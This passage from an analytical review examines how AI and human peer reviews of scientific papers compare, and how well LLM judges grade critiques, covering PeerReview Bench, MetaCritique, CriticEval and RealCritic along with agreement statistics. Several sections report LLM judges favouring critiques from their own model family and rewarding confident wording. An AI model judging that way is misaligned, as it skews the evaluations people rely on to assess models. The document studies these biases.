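The top-rated humans were wrong least often, but the models' correct points were more likely to be significant. Across all papers, the scientists rated 68% of GPT-5.2's correct points significant, compared with 53% for the top-rated humans. As a result, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated humans on the combined measure, despite being wrong more often. Its lead is statistically significant, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3 to 20 percentage points. The other two models did about as well as the top-rated humans, and all three did better than the lowest-rated humans.

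The top-rated human is a demanding standard for the machine reviews. The scientists chose the best review after rating its points, so they were more likely to choose a reviewer whose points they happened to rate generously. This probably makes the top-rated humans look slightly better than they were, and the lowest-rated ones slightly worse.

Other features of the design could favour either side. The rating form labelled the machine reviews as such, which may have lowered their ratings, as it did when Mertens and colleagues put such labels on feedback for teachers. But the models had to back up each point with quotations, while the human reviewers wrote ordinary paragraphs, so the format probably helped the models on the evidence question. Although the publishers' sites were blocked, the models may also have been trained on the published papers, or even the public reviews.

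All 82 papers were eventually published, so the results provide little evidence of how well either kind of reviewer recognises a paper that should be rejected.

### What the five-point limit does to the comparison

The five-point limit, which Kim and colleagues describe as a stricter bar for the models, restricts how many flaws a model can report but probably raises the share of its points that matter. A model has to choose which points to make and has been told to leave out minor ones, whereas journal reviewers are free to list even typos. The journal reviews contained 8.8 points on average, and the longest had 72.

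GPT-5.2's reviews had a higher share of useful points, but the top-rated human's had more of them. On average, about 5.0 points in the human's review passed all three tests, compared with about 2.4 in GPT-5.2's. Authors would also have to read about 5.5 points from the human that failed at least one test, compared with 1.7 from GPT-5.2.

The scientists' overall judgements were more even. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of assessments and preferred the human one in the rest. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were 32.1% and 30.3%. So GPT-5.2 was ahead on the share of useful points, roughly level on overall quality and behind on the number of useful points.

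The researchers later raised the limit to 15 points for a newer model, GPT-5.4. It made 7.4 points per paper instead of 3.6, and the share that passed all three tests didn't fall. This suggests that the original limit wasn't inflating that model's precision. But a model judge graded these points, as part of a benchmark called PeerReview Bench, and it gave GPT-5.2's points much higher marks than the scientists had. A more direct test would be to ask human reviewers for their five most important points and have experts rate those.

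### Missing knowledge of the field

The scientists also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the machine reviews. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the model lacked knowledge of what is normal in the field. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper, and 37 were about reviews that wrongly described something as missing from the paper.

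One paper used statistical models to project how farming affects biodiversity around the world. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the models were weakly predictive because the factors of interest explained only 5% to 36% of the variation. The figures were accurate and would be worrying in a controlled laboratory experiment. But the scientist who assessed the review replied, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!", and called 36% impressive.

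Experts who agree completely about the science could still disagree about whether such a point is correct. One might call it incorrect because the models are not weak by the standards of ecology. Another might call it correct, because the numbers are right, but not significant.

Reading errors are easier to settle. In a review of a paper on air pollution, Claude Opus 4.5 complained that the authors hadn't corrected for a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied with the line numbers of the correction. Anyone with the paper could have checked this, but it takes a specialist to know how much variation an ecological model usually explains.

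The scientists also praised the models, most often for their statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments) and for reading the authors' code (28 comments). One scientist admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so much time.

### Do machines and people find the same flaws?

Kim and colleagues counted two points as matching if they were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. GPT-5.4 compared the points in pairs, and the researchers corrected the results for its estimated error rate.

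Human reviewers mostly raised different problems from one another. Only 25.8% of one reviewer's points had a match in another human's review of the same paper. A single machine review matched about as many, 27.1%. Three machine reviews together addressed the same parts of the paper as 83.0% of the human points, but made the same complaint in only 46.3% of cases.

No human review contained a match for 26.0% of the machine points (confidence interval 16% to 35%). The scientists called 81.8% of these new points correct, compared with 84.4% of the machine points that people had also raised. The new points were less often highly significant, and 48.1% of them passed all three tests, compared with 54.8% of the shared points. Roughly one machine point in eight was therefore both new and useful (0.26 × 0.481 ≈ 0.125).

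The models overlapped much more with one another. If one picks a point at random from each of two machine reviews by different models, the points match 20.9% of the time. For two human reviews, the figure is 3.4%. Part of this difference is due to length, because a match is easier to hit at random in a short list. The chance is roughly

share of one review's points that have a match / number of points in the other review

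For two human reviews, this gives 0.258 / 8.8, or 2.9%, close to the reported figure. If human reviews had the same share of matching points but were as short as the machine reviews, which averaged 4.2 points, the result would be 0.258 / 4.2, or 6.1%. So length explains only a small part of the gap. The instruction to report only the most important problems may explain some of the rest, since several reviewers are more likely to notice the same problem if it is important.

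To see what this overlap would mean for a journal, the researchers simulated panels of three reviewers on 53 papers. They counted the points that passed all three tests and that no other reviewer on the panel had raised.

| Panel | Points per paper | Useful points raised by only one member |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one model | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| One human, two models | 17.1 | 3.5 |
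| Three models | 12.7 | 1.8 |

By this measure, replacing one human with a model does not reduce the number of useful points and leaves authors with less to read, while replacing all three cuts the number by more than half. But the measure undercounts what panels find when their members agree, because a serious flaw that two reviewers both report counts as zero, although the authors learn about it. If each shared flaw counted once instead, and we assume that two or three members raised it, the three models would find roughly 4 to 5 useful flaws per paper and the three humans roughly 6 to 8. The human panel would still be ahead, but by less.

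### How far the experts agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated all 908 points. In 85.8% of cases, the two scientists agreed on whether a point was correct. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement corrected for chance, is only 0.28, which by a common convention counts as "fair". Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, is 0.82, which the researchers label "almost perfect".

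Both statistics use the formula for chance-corrected agreement given earlier, but they estimate chance agreement differently. Let q be the average share of points that an expert marks as correct. Kappa puts chance agreement at q² + (1 − q)², as in the earlier example of two raters who don't read the critiques. AC1 uses the general formula in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, which reduces to 2q(1 − q) with two possible answers. AC1's estimate is largest when the answers are evenly split and becomes small when nearly all are the same.

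If q is about 89%, or more precisely 0.889, both published values follow:

- Kappa: chance agreement is 0.889² + 0.111² = 0.803, and (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28.
- AC1: chance agreement is 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197, and (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, call this kind of result, where raters agree on most cases but kappa is low, a paradox of kappa. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, explain that AC1 is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided data and stays closer to the raw percentage of agreement. They also warn that the labels designed for kappa are inappropriate for AC1, so "almost perfect" is misleading here.

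When one expert calls a point wrong, the other agrees about 36% of the time, assuming their disagreements split evenly. Each expert calls 11.1% of points wrong, and the two disagree on 14.2%. With an even split, the first expert calls 7.1% of all points wrong that the second calls correct. That leaves 4.0% that both call wrong, and 4.0 / 11.1 is about 36%.

The paper's appendix gives the counts needed to check this estimate. Both experts called 743 points correct and 36 wrong, and they split on the other 129. On average, an expert marked (743 + 64.5) / 908, or 88.9%, of the points correct, and the other expert confirmed 36 / (36 + 64.5), again about 36%, of the rejections. If the second expert had rejected points at random at the usual rate, they would have confirmed 11% of the first expert's rejections. The experts did considerably better than that, but one expert's rejection is still weak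 evidence that a point is wrong.

AC1 is a reasonable summary of how often two experts will give the same answer about a typical point. But measuring precision requires finding the invalid points, which are rare here, and kappa better reflects how poorly the experts agreed on those.

The two experts' agreement was also higher on the 340 machine points (kappa 0.47) than on the 568 human points (kappa 0.12). These values imply that both experts rejected about 25 machine points and 11 human points. A second expert therefore confirmed about 54% of the rejections of machine points but only 20% of the rejections of human points.

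In this sample, a single expert rejected roughly 14% of machine points and 10% of human points. Counting only the errors that both experts recognised lowers the rates to about 7% and 2%. The models may therefore make clear mistakes several times as often as people do, a larger difference than the correctness figures suggest. Alternatively, a machine's precise claim may be easier to refute than a person's vague remark, or the label may have made both experts suspicious.

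Scientists can also agree that a point is correct without having the expertise to judge it well. One scientist accepted four machine-written points about the same paper, each time noting a lack of expertise in the relevant analysis.

The experts agreed least about significance. When two experts both considered a point correct, they gave it the same rating on the three-level significance scale only 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.31). GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated humans depends mainly on these ratings. Random disagreement is unlikely to have created the lead, because noise tends to hide differences between reviewers. But a preference shared by most of the experts, such as one for points that sound important, could have contributed to it.

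### Other comparisons with experts

Machine reviews have improved quickly relative to human ones. Kim and colleagues note that in a 2020 test of an early system, ReviewRobot, experts preferred its comments to human ones in 20% of comparisons. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) cites a later survey by Liang and colleagues in which 57.4% of researchers found GPT-4's feedback helpful and 82.4% found it more beneficial than feedback from at least some human reviewers.

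Models from that period were poor at deciding whether to accept or reject a paper. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* (Moshirfar, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and a Gemini model to review 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers had rejected 73% of them, and the models rejected 2%.

Machine reviews did better than human ones in two 2026 comparisons that used more recent models, but the judges rated each review as a whole. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (*AI as a peer reviewer*, 2026) collected 77 human reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts and generated 41 machine reviews. They rewrote all the reviews in one format to disguise their origin, and two editors scored them on seven qualities. The machine reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. Each quality had only three possible scores, so a review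 could earn full marks for precision while containing a false point. The researchers didn't measure how well the two editors agreed.

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 draft papers with 134 unusually good human reviews of the same drafts, written by well-paid experts. The main judge, GPT-5.5, ranked the machine review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the comparison. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors also preferred the machine reviews in a large majority of cases.

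King and Worthington also found that the machine reviews had about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones, relative to their length or number of claims. This is the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model and may make fewer mistakes, but the two teams also checked different things. King and Worthington compared claims with the manuscript, which exposes reading errors but not ignorance of what is normal in a field. An objection like the one about biodiversity models could pass their check, because its figures match the paper.

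Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, doubts that former editors can judge the scientific depth of a review when they haven't read the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers have. Authors know their papers well, though they may resent criticism. Li cites a survey by Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026), *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, in which authors who had received both human and AI reviews rated the human ones better on everything except clarity and politeness. These authors overwhelmingly preferred to use AI to check a manuscript before submitting it rather than to replace human reviewers.

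## Language models as graders of critiques: MetaCritique, CriticEval and PeerReview Bench

Nobody can repeat the 45 scientists' work for every new model, so researchers often use a language model as the judge instead. MetaCritique and CriticEval, both from 2024, used GPT-4 as the judge in different ways. GPT-4 is long out of date, but PeerReview Bench, from 2026, still uses versions of both designs.

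### Checking a critique statement by statement

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced a method called MetaCritique. GPT-4 first writes a correct answer to the question and its own critique of the answer under review, which serves as the reference. It then splits both critiques into their smallest self-contained statements. To measure precision, it decides whether each statement in the critique is true. To measure recall, it decides whether the critique contains or implies each statement in the reference critique. The scores are

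precision = true statements / all statements in the critique

recall = reference statements that the critique covers / all reference statements

In one example, a sentence explains that Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and the question is which one. A model picks Kevin, but then explains that Nick is the one in bed. A critique by Vicuna-33B, a small open model of the time, calls the answer correct and the explanation unclear. GPT-4 splits this critique into seven statements and marks five as true, so precision is 5/7. The critique covers two of the five reference statements, so recall is 2/5. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 20/39, or 0.51. (The paper misprints it as 10/39.)

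This critique approves a wrong answer, yet its precision is 71%. Every statement counts equally, so the mistaken verdict lowers the score no more than a mistaken remark about style would. True statements also raise the score even if they don't point out a flaw. GPT-4 counted two reference statements as covered, and one of them, that the model should interpret the question correctly before answering, applies to almost any wrong answer.

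Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 flawed answers, each with one critique by a person and two by models. Postgraduate students and GPT-4 labelled the same statements. GPT-4 matched the students' labels for 85% to 89% of statements, depending on the task and the source of the critique. Another postgraduate, who labelled a sample of 100 statements, matched the other students' labels 85% to 90% of the time.

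GPT-4 correctly judged the truth of 89.1% of the statements in human-written critiques, but this is weak evidence that it can tell true statements from false ones, because 87.6% of the statements were true. A judge that always answered "true" would have been right about 290 of the 331 statements, and GPT-4 was right about 295. The result for model-written critiques is much better evidence, because only 71.9% of their statements were true and GPT-4 still judged 88.0% correctly.

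The researchers also compared MetaCritique with asking GPT-4 to mark a critique from 1 to 7. On model-written critiques, MetaCritique's F1 scores had a correlation of 0.89 with scores based on the students' labels, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4's marks. But the scores based on the students' labels used the same formula, reference critiques and division into statements as MetaCritique. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4 could assign the labels much as people did, but not that the formula measures what makes a critique good. In a more independent check, the critique that MetaCritique rated higher of two tended to lead to a better revision.

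Another problem with using GPT-4's critique as the reference is that a critic gets no credit in recall for finding a real flaw that GPT-4 missed. In Sun and colleagues' ranking of critics, AUTO-J, a small model trained on critiques by GPT-4, came first with an F1 of 71%, compared with 64% for people. People were more precise (83% against 76%) but covered less of the reference critiques (61% against 71%). They may have covered less partly because they wrote shorter critiques, but AUTO-J may also have learned to raise the points that GPT-4 usually raises.

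### Giving the judge a critique that people have checked

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the second design. GPT-4 drafted the reference critiques, and human annotators reviewed and corrected them. The benchmark covers nine tasks, including translation, summarising, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 reads each new critique alongside the reference and gives it a score from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8.

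To test whether such scores are reliable, the researchers had several models rate critiques that three people had also rated. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's ratings and the human ones, which is 100 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model judge | With the reference critique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 66.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 39.0 | 22.4 |
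| Claude-instant-1 | 36.9 | 19.9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 17.3 | 16.4 |

The reference clearly helped GPT-4, much as a human critique helped Gemini 2.5 Pro in the small test by Wang and colleagues. It hardly helped GPT-3.5, so a judge may need to be fairly capable to use a reference. Lan and colleagues call GPT-4 reliable with a reference, but the average for human raters was 79.0, so people still agreed with each other more than GPT-4 agreed with them. GPT-4 came closer on critiques that compare two answers, with 70.3 against 76.6 for people.

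Reliability may also depend on the base task. The average correlation across all the models tested was about 23 for mathematics and coding but only 3 for the other five tasks, which included translation, summarising and general chat. Most of these models were much weaker than GPT-4, so the averages are weak evidence about GPT-4. Still, a judge that works well on mathematics may not work equally well on summaries.

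GPT-4 also had several roles in this benchmark. It drafted the references, was one of the critics tested, and graded the results. Its critiques of single answers scored 7.8, while no other model in the main comparison scored above 6.1. GPT-4 may well have been the best critic, but some of its lead could come from its critiques resembling the references it drafted. Lan and colleagues could have tested this by having people grade a sample of the critiques without seeing the references.

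References written entirely by people avoid that problem but can be incomplete. *CoCoReviewBench*, a benchmark of 3,900 papers from two AI conferences, notes that human reviews often miss important issues and are sometimes wrong. It therefore scores an AI reviewer only on the categories of issue that the human reviews of the same paper cover. It also uses the discussions between authors, reviewers and meta-reviewers to filter out unreliable reviews.

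### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench from their study with the 45 scientists. It covers 78 of the 82 papers and measures precision and recall. For precision, a model judge answers the scientists' three questions about each point in a review: whether it is correct, significant and well supported. The judge can open the paper's figures and code and search the web, but has no reference review. For recall, GPT-5.4 takes the human reviewers' points that passed all three questions and checks how many of them the critic also raised.

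Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 score of the 12 models tested, at 50.9%, with a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 38.4%. Kim and colleagues write that a substantial gap to the human ceiling remains. However, a recall of 100% would be an unfair target for any single reviewer, because the reference points come from up to three people, and in the original study only about a quarter of one person's points had a match in another's review. A single human reviewer's score would be a more useful comparison, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

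The limit of five points per review also lowers recall. Papers have ten reference points on average, so a critic whose points each match one reference point can find at most half of them on a typical paper. Raising GPT-5.4's limit to 15 points increased its F1 from 41.4% to 58.6%, which moved it from well behind Claude Opus 4.5 to well ahead, though Claude still had the five-point limit. A ranking by F1 therefore partly reflects how many points each critic was allowed to make.

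### A judge that always answers "correct"

Kim and colleagues tested three models as judges on the 908 points that two scientists had rated independently. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first scientist about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the second scientist did (85.8%). GPT-5.4 agreed with the first scientist 82.0% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.5%. They treat this agreement as the basis for using a model to measure precision.

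But the scientists marked about 89% of points as correct, so a judge that always answered "correct" would agree with a scientist about 89% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the three judges, did slightly worse, with an average agreement of 86.6% across the two scientists.

The judges may still be useful, but a better test is how they handle the few points that are wrong. Both scientists rejected 36 points, of which GPT-5.4 rejected 23 (64%) and wrongly accepted 13. It also wrongly rejected 41 of the 743 points that both scientists accepted. So among the points on which the scientists agreed, only 23 of its 64 rejections were correct.

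That makes 54 mistakes, while a judge that always answered "correct" would have made 36. The true number may be higher, because the agreement percentages that Kim and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4 imply about 97 mistakes on the same points. The paper doesn't reconcile the two counts.

The researchers attribute the 41 wrong rejections mainly to what they call the partial-evidence trap, in which the judge finds something in the paper that answers part of a complaint and dismisses the whole complaint. In one case, a reviewer asked the authors to report the number of patients behind each analysis "in a consistent manner". GPT-5.4 rejected the request because the paper usually gave the numbers. Both scientists accepted it because the complaint was about the inconsistency.

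Another source of error is that the judge rates all the reviews of a paper in one conversation, so an early mistake can affect later ratings. Some of the human comments on one paper seemed to be about a different paper, and after GPT-5.4 flagged these, it also dismissed comments that were about the right one. Judging each point in a fresh conversation would prevent this, but the judge would have to reread the paper each time.

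### Higher marks than the experts gave

Three of the critics in the benchmark also took part in the original study, so one can compare the two sets of results directly.

| Critic | Points that passed, according to scientists | Precision on PeerReview Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The order is the same, but the model judge scored GPT-5.2 and Claude much higher than the scientists did. In their appendix on the benchmark, Kim and colleagues don't explain the difference or name the model that judged precision. The four papers left out of the benchmark are too few to account for the difference.

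One likely cause is the wording of the judge's prompt. The scientists' form reserved the top rating for insightful concerns that would meaningfully improve the paper. The judge's prompt sets a lower bar, describing missing methodological details and undefined figure labels as typically significant and reserving the middle rating for trivial typos and matters of style.

The scientists' ratings give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If the judge agreed with them about everything, except that it rated every "marginally significant" point as "significant", about 78% of GPT-5.2's points would pass, along with 76% of Claude's and 71% of Gemini's. Claude's benchmark score almost exactly matches this estimate, but GPT-5.2's is 11 percentage points higher and Gemini's is 17 lower, so the lower bar can't be the whole explanation.

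GPT-5.2's precision of 88.9% is higher than the share of its points that the scientists called correct (86.2%), even before they considered significance or evidence. Unless its reviews in the benchmark were better than those in the original study, the judge must have passed some points that scientists would call wrong. A developer shouldn't read the benchmark's precision as the share of points an expert would endorse.

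### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Researchers can adjust a judge's results if they know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Kim and colleagues did this when they used GPT-5.4 to count how often two reviewers raise the same point. They first tested it on 164 pairs of points that people had labelled. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of the 70 matching pairs (a sensitivity of 87.1%) and 91 of the 94 non-matching pairs (a specificity of 96.8%).

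Let π be the true share of pairs that match. The judge reports a match for most of these pairs, and by mistake for a few of the others. The share of pairs it reports as matching is therefore

p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

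If the judge labels 6% of pairs as matches, the corrected share is (0.06 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or 3.3%. The correction is large because matches are rare. Among 10,000 pairs with 330 true matches, the judge correctly labels about 287 as matches. It also labels about 309 of the other 9,670 pairs as matches, so more than half of its matches are false.

These numbers are close to the study's result for pairs of human reviewers, where the raw share was 6.0% and the corrected share 3.4%. For pairs of different AI reviewers, the correction barely changed the share, from 20.7% to 20.9%. The AI pairs overlapped about three and a half times as much as the human pairs before the correction, and about six times as much after it.

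*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval, for model judges in general. The interval matters here because the specificity depends on only three false matches in 94 pairs. The corrected overlap between human reviewers would be 5.7% with one false match and 0.8% with five. Kim and colleagues report an interval of 0% to 7.7% for this overlap.

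The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the test set as in the full data. The 164 test pairs included no pairs of human points, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this assumption. The rates may differ, because both points were about the same part of the paper in 29% of the non-matching test pairs (27 of 94), but in only about 9% of the non-matching pairs of human points. If such pairs are the easiest to mistake for matches, the judge makes false matches less often in the full data than in the test set, and human reviewers overlap more than 3.4%.

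Some judges are so inaccurate that a formula can't reliably correct their results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge meant to find defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. On one test set it reported no defects, so no formula can recover the true number from its output.

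The same algebra shows that something besides ordinary error affected the precision scores on PeerReview Bench. If a judge has the same error rates for every critic, then

difference in reported precision = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in true precision

The factor in brackets is never more than 1, so such a judge makes critics look more alike than they are. But GPT-5.2 led Gemini by 9.8 points in the scientists' ratings and by 35.5 points on the benchmark. If the scientists' ratings are correct, the judge must have made different kinds of mistakes about the two critics. Chance and the scientists' inconsistency could explain part of the discrepancy, but their effects would have to be very large to explain all of it.

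Researchers would have to correct scores like these separately for each critic, by asking experts to rate a sample of its points and using those ratings to estimate the judge's error rates. This would take far less time than the original study, but they would have to repeat it for each new model.

### Preferences for a model's own family

A judge could make different mistakes about different critics because it prefers critiques by models from its own company. If GPT-5.4 was the judge in PeerReview Bench, the results would be consistent with this, since GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 got the two highest precision scores. But the scientists also put GPT-5.2 first, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the judge had this preference.

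*Beyond the Surface* (2025) explains that this kind of bias is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own answers higher marks may be biased or may really have written better answers. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT and Claude judges still tended to favour answers from their own model families. Both studies were about answers, however, and a judge might behave differently with critiques.

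Kim and colleagues looked for self-preference in the judging of critiques. GPT-5.4 agreed with the scientists about the correctness of 90.0% of GPT-5.2's points, compared with 85.3% of all machine-written points. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with them less often about its own family's points (85.7%) than about all machine-written points (88.2%). Kim and colleagues interpret these differences as a self-preference that varies between models and questions. But agreement with scientists doesn't show whether a judge is generous. If most of a model's points are correct, a judge that accepts all of them will agree with the scientists very often. A better test would count how often each judge accepts bad points from its own family and from others.

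*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured preferences more directly. Judges from three model families each chose the better of two pieces of feedback on the same story. The Gemma judge preferred feedback from its own family 3.8 percentage points more often than the other judges did, and the Llama judge 2.6 points more often, while the Qwen judge preferred its own family's feedback 2.8 points less often. These effects are small and differ in direction. Because each judge was compared only with the other judges, a preference that all three shared would not show up.

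### Length and confident wording

Model judges often prefer longer answers, but there is less evidence that they prefer longer critiques. Lan and colleagues found no sign that GPT-4 gave longer critiques higher scores when it had a concise reference to compare them with. They didn't report whether this was also true without the reference.

The judge in PeerReview Bench evidently didn't give reviews better scores just for making more points. OpenAIReview, a public reviewing tool running on Claude Opus 4.7, made 18.6 points per paper, while the same model made 4.7 when it followed Kim and colleagues' own procedure. OpenAIReview's recall was only slightly higher (41.0% against 39.0%), and its precision was much lower (57.6% against 71.5%). The two systems differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of points.

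Confident wording may be a bigger problem. Ten of the 13 wrong points that GPT-5.4 accepted were written by AI reviewers, often in precise technical language. In one, the reviewer claimed that a paper on relative-abundance data attempted something mathematically impossible, and named a real statistical problem as the reason. GPT-5.4 agreed, but both scientists rejected the point because the paper's method dealt with that problem.

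GPT-5.4 also sometimes judged loosely worded human points too harshly. One reviewer complained that the text didn't refer to several of the figures. GPT-5.4 rejected this because the text cited every figure, but both scientists accepted it, apparently because they took the reviewer to mean that the paper didn't discuss the figures properly.

Kim and colleagues' counts only weakly support their conclusion that the judge is more lenient with machine-written points than with human ones, a difference they call statistically meaningful. GPT-5.4 accepted 10 of the 25 machine-written points that both scientists rejected (40%) and 3 of the 11 human ones (27%). It rejected 29 of the 470 human points that both scientists accepted (6.2%) and 12 of the 273 machine-written ones (4.4%). Both differences fit their conclusion, but either could easily be due to chance.

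A simple way to separate the effects of wording and content would be to rewrite each critique in a hesitant and a confident style and compare the marks. Nobody seems to have done this with critiques, but *Style over Substance?* (2026) rewrote scientific papers in more and less confident language and had models review them. GPT-5.5 gave the confident versions higher scores than the originals.

### Biases that judges share

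Using judges from several companies should reduce the effect of family preferences, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. The three judges tested for PeerReview Bench agreed with one another about significance in 85% to 89% of cases. They agreed with the scientists in 54% to 65% of cases, and the scientists agreed with each other in 60%. The models seem to share a standard for what matters in a paper that differs from the scientists' standard. Kim and colleagues note that they have no direct evidence about which standard is better.

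In at least some cases, the scientists had relevant knowledge that the judge lacked. A paper on batteries reported Coulombic efficiencies (the share of the charge put into a battery that comes out again) of more than 100%. An AI reviewer objected to this, and GPT-5.4 rated the objection significant because efficiency is one of the main measures of a battery's performance. Both scientists rated it not significant, since values slightly above 100% are a familiar measurement artefact in that field. The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers was also that they lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field, so a model judge may miss the mistakes that AI critics are most likely to make.

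## Judging a critique by the revision it produces: RealCritic and later tests

A model judge has to decide whether a critique is right, and GPT-5.4 often got this wrong for complaints about scientific papers. Researchers can avoid that step by giving the critique to a reviser and checking whether the answer improves. In the 2022 summarisation experiment and the ICLR 2025 trial with human reviewers, someone still had to judge whether the revised text was better. If the base task is a maths problem with a known answer, a program can check the revised answer against it.

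### Right verdicts with poor reasons

Earlier benchmarks also used answer keys, but only to score the critic's verdict on whether an answer was correct. *CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) collected about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and other kinds of reasoning, slightly more than half of them wrong. It scored each critic by its F1 at identifying the wrong answers, which combines precision (the share of rejected answers that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that were rejected). The critic's reasons did not affect the score.

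Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, tested whether a correct verdict is a good sign of a good critique. They took mathematics problems from CriticBench, had the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write the critiques, and asked graduate students to judge them. The criterion depended on the verdict:

- If the critique correctly rejected a wrong solution, it was low-quality if it missed the real error.
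- If it correctly accepted a right solution, it was low-quality if it claimed that one of the steps contained an error.
- If its verdict was wrong, it was low-quality only if its analysis contradicted that verdict.

| Verdict | High-quality critiques | Low-quality critiques | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ("matched") | 55.3% | 26.0% | 81.3% |
| Wrong ("unmatched") | 14.6% | 4.1% | 18.7% |
| All verdicts | 69.9% | 30.1% | 100% |

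The 69.9% counted as high-quality includes 14.6 percentage points of critiques that reached the wrong verdict and argued for it consistently. For example, a critique would count as high-quality if it rejected a correct solution and invented an error to justify the rejection. Few readers would call that good, so 55.3% is a better estimate of the share of good critiques.

CriticBench would give credit for all the correct verdicts, which made up 81.3% of the total. About a third of those (26.0 / 81.3) came with poor reasons, slightly more than the 20–30% that Wang and colleagues found when models chose between two answers. Tang and colleagues write that about 30% of low-quality critiques pass as high-quality. In their table, the figure is 86% (26.0 / 30.1), and 30% is the share of all critiques that were low-quality. The sample was small, and they describe it as 100 problems, though the percentages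 fit 123 critiques.

### Critique and correction in one loop

RealCritic scores a critique by the corrected solution it produces. The model goes through a solution step by step, stops at the first error and gives a verdict. If it found an error, it copies the steps before the error and tries to complete the solution correctly. Its score is the share of final answers that match the answer key. The same model writes both the critique and the correction in a single response.

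RealCritic has about 2,100 questions from eight datasets. Five datasets cover mathematics, and the other three contain multiple-choice questions, mostly on science. The benchmark has three modes. In self-critique, a model critiques its own solution. In cross-critique, it critiques a solution by another model, and half of these solutions are correct. In the iterative mode, the researchers ask the model "Are you sure your critic is correct?" and have it analyse the solution again, for several rounds.

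All the models tested are now long out of date. The table shows the share of correct final answers, averaged over the eight datasets.

| Model | Solving the problem directly | After self-critique | After cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
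| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique lowered the average accuracy of five of the six models. The exception was o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. But its gain came from two datasets, ARC and College Math, where its first attempts were unusually poor. It solved 20% of the College Math problems on its first attempt, while the other models solved 40% to 46%. Perhaps o1-mini often gave its first answer in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. On the other six datasets, self-critique lowered its accuracy by about 3 points on average.

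In cross-critique, only Mistral Large and o1-mini did better with another model's solution in front of them than they did solving the problems on their own (first column). Qwen2.5-72B-Math did 9 points worse. Every model still seems to do well, because Tang and colleagues compare the results with the 50% of solutions that were correct at the start. But a model could also ignore the solution and solve the problem itself, so the first column is a relevant baseline too.

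One reason is that the models spoiled correct solutions. In a separate test with only wrong solutions, Qwen2.5-72B repaired 39.7%. If it repaired the same share in the main test, it must have spoiled about a quarter of the correct solutions to end at 57.2%. CriticBench shows the same problem. Averaged over 15 models, 48.4% of answers were correct at the start and 46.5% after correction. When the researchers let the models correct only the wrong answers, the average rose to 55.1%.

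In the iterative mode, three of the models got steadily worse, while o1-mini kept most of its advantage. This mode also tests whether a model maintains a correct critique when someone questions it, which is a different skill from finding errors.

### What to subtract

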